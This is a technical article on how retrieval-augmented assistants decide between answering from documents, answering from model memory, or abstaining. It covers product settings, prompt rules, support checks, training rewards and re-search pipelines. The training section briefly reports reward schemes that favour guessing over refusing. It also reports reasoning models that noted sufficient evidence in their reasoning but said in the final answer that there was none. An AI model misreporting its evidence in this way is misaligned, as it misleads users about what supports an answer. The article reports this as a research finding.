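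Abstaining can be worth more or less than 0. If the help desk passes unanswered questions to a person, the user still gets an answer after a wait, so abstaining might be worth 0.4. The threshold then becomes $(0.4 + c)/(1 + c)$, which is 70% when $c$ is 1. If nobody else can supply the information and the user needs it urgently, abstaining is worth less than 0 and the threshold falls.

The rule leaves out verifiability. A correct answer is more useful with a supporting page, because the user can confirm it and show it to others. This is a reason to search harder for a page before answering from memory.

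It also omits disclosure, which can lower the cost of a mistake if it prompts people to check. Suppose a share $k$ of users check a labelled answer and catch any error before it does harm. The average cost of a wrong answer falls to $(1-k)c$, and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{(1-k)c}{1+(1-k)c}$$

For the drug dose, the threshold falls to 90.8% if nine in ten users check the answer. It falls only to 98.9% if one in ten checks, which is roughly the rate at which people checked citations in the trust experiment described earlier. A label therefore does little for dangerous questions unless the designer also makes sure somebody checks the answer.

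### Settings in current products

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company assistants, or "agents", has a setting named "Use general knowledge". Microsoft advises designers to turn it off if they want an agent to use only the sources they have supplied. According to a Microsoft support note, an agent with the setting on uses both those sources and the model's own knowledge, and falls back on the model's knowledge when the documents lack an answer.

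The general knowledge setting applies to a whole agent, so it must be the same for questions about screenshots and questions about refunds. It can also override whatever else the agent is meant to do when a search fails. Another Microsoft note describes an agent that was supposed to follow a prepared procedure when it did not recognise a question, but with the setting on, it answered anyway.

In its product overview, Microsoft calls the setting "Allow ungrounded responses". The two names describe different rules. If a model recalls that the University of Southampton dates from 1862 and the retrieved page gives the same year, the answer breaks a ban on general knowledge but not a ban on ungrounded responses. A system can enforce a ban on ungrounded responses by comparing the answer with the page, but to enforce a ban on general knowledge it would have to know which source the model used.

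Turning the setting off may not keep memory out. An undated Microsoft support note describes a customer who turned it off and found that the agent still seemed to mix learned knowledge with the specified source. The note suggests that the setting "may not be functioning as intended" and that the model may not keep its sources apart. This is one customer's report with a tentative explanation, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. In its FAQ, Microsoft describes measures to stop the model from answering from its training data but warns that its safeguards are not foolproof. It also tells designers to note their chosen model's training cutoff date, which would matter little if memory never affected the answers.

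Agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, have a similar option called `discourage_model_knowledge`, which is off by default. Microsoft says that an agent with the option on "doesn't use model knowledge", a stronger claim than the option's name suggests. The option is one of a group of settings that inject special instructions into the prompt, so it is probably no stronger than an instruction a designer could write by hand.

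Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), answers only from company data by default. According to AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business*, an administrator can let it fall back on the model's knowledge when the search finds nothing. A separate option lets users bypass the company's documents and question the model directly. That option has been on by default in new applications since October 31, 2024, and works even if the administrator has forbidden fallback. Users who choose it at least know that the answer doesn't come from company documents.

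AWS closed Q Business to new customers on July 31, 2026 and recommends its successor, Amazon Quick, which has different defaults. Quick normally draws on all the connected data and the model's own knowledge. An agent that a designer has linked to particular resources still uses the model's knowledge, and AWS states that users cannot change this. The strictest arrangement is to attach a "space", a shared collection of files and data, to a conversation. Quick then answers from that collection and tells the user if the answer isn't there. The user can ask it to search more widely, and it does so for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes the scope again.

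A company that moves from Amazon Q Business to Quick can lose its documents-only restriction without noticing. AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change* explains that customers can connect an existing Q Business index to Quick, but their guardrails do not transfer. Those guardrails include the documents-only setting.

Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about files that the user uploads, starts from the strict rule. Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* states that chat responses "only use data from your sources", with an exception for users who explicitly ask for something more creative. Each citation opens the quoted passage, which makes checking easy. (Google renamed the product Notebook in July 2026, according to the guide *Use Notebook (NotebookLM) with Gemini*.)

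### Instructions in the prompt

The way to enforce strict grounding that takes the least extra computation is to tell the model to use only the context. This adds a few words to each request and needs no extra model call.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may rely on knowledge from its training when the context contradicts that knowledge, for example when the context describes crabs as fictional. The guide recommends stating that the context is the only source of truth for the session, and its sample instruction begins by telling the model that it is a "strictly grounded assistant".

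Models vary in how well they follow instructions to keep to their documents, as the contrast between *In RAG We Trust?* and Joren and colleagues' study showed. In a Microsoft online question session (2025), an employee suggested adding the rule "Do not use general knowledge to respond to questions" to an agent for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing service. A user tried it during the session and replied that the agent still answered from general knowledge. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why designers should test an instruction with questions the model can answer from memory but not from the documents.

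Other parts of the prompt can weaken a grounding rule that used to work. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 questions to answer from supplied text. An answer passed if it had a citation marker and the expected words, or followed the rule for unknown answers.

| Prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task instructions | 26 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
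| Generic rules added to the user's prompt | 9 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| General guidance that explicitly kept the source-only rule | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The same generic rules slightly improved one model's results and greatly worsened the other's. Even guidance written to preserve the source-only rule lowered both models' scores, although Llama's drop of three answers could be chance. Commey ran each case once and did not check whether the cited text supported the answers, so the scores measure only whether the answers followed the required form. These results are a good reason to repeat the grounding tests after every prompt change, even one unrelated to grounding.

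### Checking support before the user sees the answer

A system can also compare the finished answer with the retrieved text and withhold, rewrite or label any claim that lacks support. This check enforces a ban on ungrounded responses, which is all most organisations want from strict grounding.

Q Business has an optional check of this kind, called hallucination mitigation. When it detects a hallucination with high confidence, it sends a corrected version of the answer. AWS warns that the check slows responses. The check doesn't cover answers based on tables or on transcripts of images, audio and video. It is also incompatible with chat orchestration, the feature that routes requests between data sources and other tools. Orchestration is on by default and the check is off, so an administrator who wants the check has to turn orchestration off.

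A check for unsupported answers also makes mistakes. For example, it might miss 10% of unsupported answers and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. How much these mistakes matter depends on how good the search is.

| | Good search | Poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers in every 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Unsupported answers caught | 9 | 36 |
| Supported answers wrongly flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Share of flagged answers that were supported | 50% | 14% |

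When the search is good, half of what the gate blocks is sound. Setting the gate to act only at high confidence, as Q Business does, should reduce these false alarms but let more unsupported claims through.

Even a perfect gate would block correct answers from memory, because it withholds any answer the documents don't support. Withholding those answers would have sharply cut PageRecall's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Under the decision rule, that loss can be acceptable for questions about drug doses. For a help desk, showing the answer with a note that the documents don't support it would usually be better.

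### Training models to stay grounded

Developers who can train a model may try to train it to rely on the documents instead of telling it to in the prompt. Sim and colleagues used a method called Ground-GRPO, in which the model writes eight responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They first trained on 300 questions that the documents could answer, then on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Leaving out points for formatting, the later stage scores a response with a single claim as follows.

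| Do the documents contain the answer? | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct, with a correct citation | 1.5 |
| Yes | Correct, with a wrong citation | 0.5 |
| Yes | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Yes | Refusal | 0 |
| No | Refusal | About 1 |
| No | Any answer, even a correct one | 0 |

The rewards in the last two rows train the model to stay strictly grounded in the documents, since an answer from memory earns nothing however likely it is to be right. But when the documents are sufficient, the scheme is lenient about wrong answers, which earn more than a refusal. Suppose the model estimates that the documents contain the answer with probability $q$, and that it would certainly extract and cite the answer if they do. Answering earns $1.5q$ on average and refusing earns about $1-q$, so answering earns more whenever $q$ is above 40%. A developer of a medical assistant would want to change these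 rewards.

Training small models (4–8 billion parameters) raised their Trust-Score, a metric that rewards refusals when the documents are insufficient, by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for those that do not. On ExpertQA, whose questions were not used in training, the score of Qwen3 8B without reasoning rose from 39.1 to 60.9, while the share of questions it answered fell from 98.6% to 29.1%. That is close to the share that could be answered from the documents, which was about 31%, as inferred from the refusal score of a model that answered everything. But the answer-correctness part of Qwen3 8B's score fell from 37.0 to 29.6, so it did worse on the questions it should have answered.

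Training can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Before training, the version of Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning answered only 1–4% of questions on three test sets. Afterwards it answered all of them, including those the documents could not answer. It may have learned to answer everything in the first stage, which had no unanswerable questions, and then refused too rarely in the second stage for the reward to reinforce refusals. Reasoning models sometimes identified enough evidence in their written reasoning but said in the final response that there was none.

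Joren and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing some of the answers in the training data with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With Mistral, an open model, some versions of the training made the model abstain more but give fewer correct answers. Training also fixes this balance in the model's weights, so a company that wants a strict medical assistant and a permissive help desk may need two models.

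### Searching again

If the documents exist and the search has merely missed them, neither abstaining nor answering from memory is the best response. In June 2026, Google released a preview of a system that checks whether it has enough information and searches again if it does not. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe how it works:

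1. A planning component decides which collections to search, and another turns the request into several queries.
2. The system retrieves passages and writes a draft answer.
3. A sufficiency check compares the request, the passages and the draft, and lists anything that is missing.
4. If something is missing, the system writes new queries aimed at the gap and searches again.
5. Once the check finds nothing missing, a model writes the final answer.

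In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medicines, dietary restrictions and allergic reactions after knee surgery. The initial search finds the medicines and dietary restrictions. The check flags the missing allergy information and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events", and this second search finds the relevant notes.

The example ends well because the notes exist. If the patient had never had an allergic reaction, there might be no record to find, and the system would eventually have to stop searching without concluding that there had been no reaction. It would then face the original choice between abstaining and answering from the model's memory, which contains nothing about the patient.

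Rashtchian and Juan tested the system on 824 multi-step questions with a collection of 2,676 PDF documents. It answered 90.1% correctly even when it also had to choose between the right collection and three irrelevant ones. They report accuracy up to 34% higher than with ordinary RAG, but the system also plans and rewrites queries, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the sufficiency check contributes. The judge compared answers with a reference and not with the documents, so correct answers from memory counted too. One question was about the lengths of the final episodes of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, which a large model may well remember.

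Response times with one collection and with four were within 3% of each other, but Rashtchian and Juan do not compare them with those of ordinary RAG. The system is presumably slower, because every extra round requires another search and more model calls.

The decision rule can show when another search is worth the delay. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the model has a 60% chance of being right from memory, so answering at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If another search has an even chance of finding a page that makes a right answer almost certain, searching first and answering from memory if the search fails is worth about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The search is worth running unless the delay reduces that value by more than 0.4, or 40% of the value of a right answer.

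Unneeded searches lowered accuracy in Mo and colleagues' experiment, and further searches made models in the Minecraft study less likely to admit that they lacked an answer. A check that identifies a specific gap should reduce unneeded searches, but the system still needs a firm rule for what to do when the gap remains.

### Combining a sufficiency check with the model's confidence

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient throws away correct answers from memory, while relying on the model's confidence ignores whether it has any evidence. Joren and colleagues combined the two in a small classifier that predicts whether an answer will be right. In a simplified form, it computes

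$$\text{score} = \sigma(b + w_1 s + w_2 r)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and $r$ is the model's estimate that its answer is correct. The classifier learns the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$ from questions with known answers, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The system answers if this score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Insufficient context can therefore lower the score without ruling out an answer. For example, the system may give a university's founding year without a supporting page if $r$ is very high, but not if it is only moderate.

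To estimate an open model's confidence, the researchers sampled 20 of its answers to each question and repeatedly asked it whether they were correct. That would have been too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each.

The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that is cheaper to run than Gemini 1.5 Pro. FLAMe reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the system counts the whole context as sufficient if any one chunk is. This could mislabel the context for multi-step questions. If one chunk names the university where Stanton works and another gives the year it was founded, the two together answer the question, but neither is sufficient alone.

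Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence estimate raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of the questions right and the classifier gave the label a weight of zero.

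The method works with any model, and a designer can change the threshold without retraining. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the decision rule gives the threshold, so a help desk with $c = 1$ would answer when the score is above 0.5 and a dosing assistant with $c = 99$ when it is above 0.99. The researchers instead report average accuracy over all the questions answered, which can hide answers that should have been withheld. For example, if half the answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 55% chance, the average is 75%, which is above a threshold of 70% even though half the answers fall below it.

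### Separate and labelled answers

A designer can also let the assistant use its memory but have it give remembered answers separately from those it reads. In DisentQA, an early version of this idea published in 2022, Ella Neeman and colleagues trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. Some training passages were altered to contain a false answer, and the model had to give that as the passage's answer and the original answer as the remembered one. When the passage was irrelevant, the model had to report that the passage did not answer the question, but it could still answer from memory.

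The two answers are most useful when they differ. If the passage gives 1871 and memory gives 1862, the user can see the conflict and investigate. If both give 1862, the model may have copied the year from the passage into both answers, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. The reliability of the labels depends on how well the model can separate its sources, which is hardest to test when the sources agree.

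Running the model twice avoids this problem. The system asks the question once without documents and once with an instruction to use only the documents, then shows both answers. It can reliably label the first answer as coming from memory, as it can the document that Astute RAG has the model write without sources. The second answer still needs a check that the documents support it. This method requires an extra model call.

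Answering once from the documents and once from memory can fail when a question needs both. Suppose a user asks when Neville Stanton's employer was founded, and the retrieved page names the university but doesn't give the year. The model may not remember where Stanton works without the page, and it can't get the year from the page alone, so both attempts can fail. A system could instead take the university's name from the page and ask the model for its founding year in a new request without documents. It could then tell the user that the page names the University of Southampton as Stanton's employer, and that the year 1862 comes from the model's general knowledge.

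Some products already label parts of an answer. When users ask Amazon Quick about dashboards and datasets, it attaches an explanation that lists the filters, calculations and assumptions behind each number. According to AWS, the assumptions include definitions that the model took from the data or from "world knowledge". If an employee asks about "active customers", the explanation could show that the model used a common definition instead of the company's own. The employee can check the calculation by rerunning it, but it is harder to verify that the stated source of a definition is correct.

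In Copilot Studio, a designer can mark a source as official, and answers that use it then begin with a distinctive notice. Microsoft notes that this feature does not yet work with generative orchestration, the mode in which the agent chooses its own tools and sources. The general-knowledge setting requires that mode, so designers cannot yet use both features in one agent.
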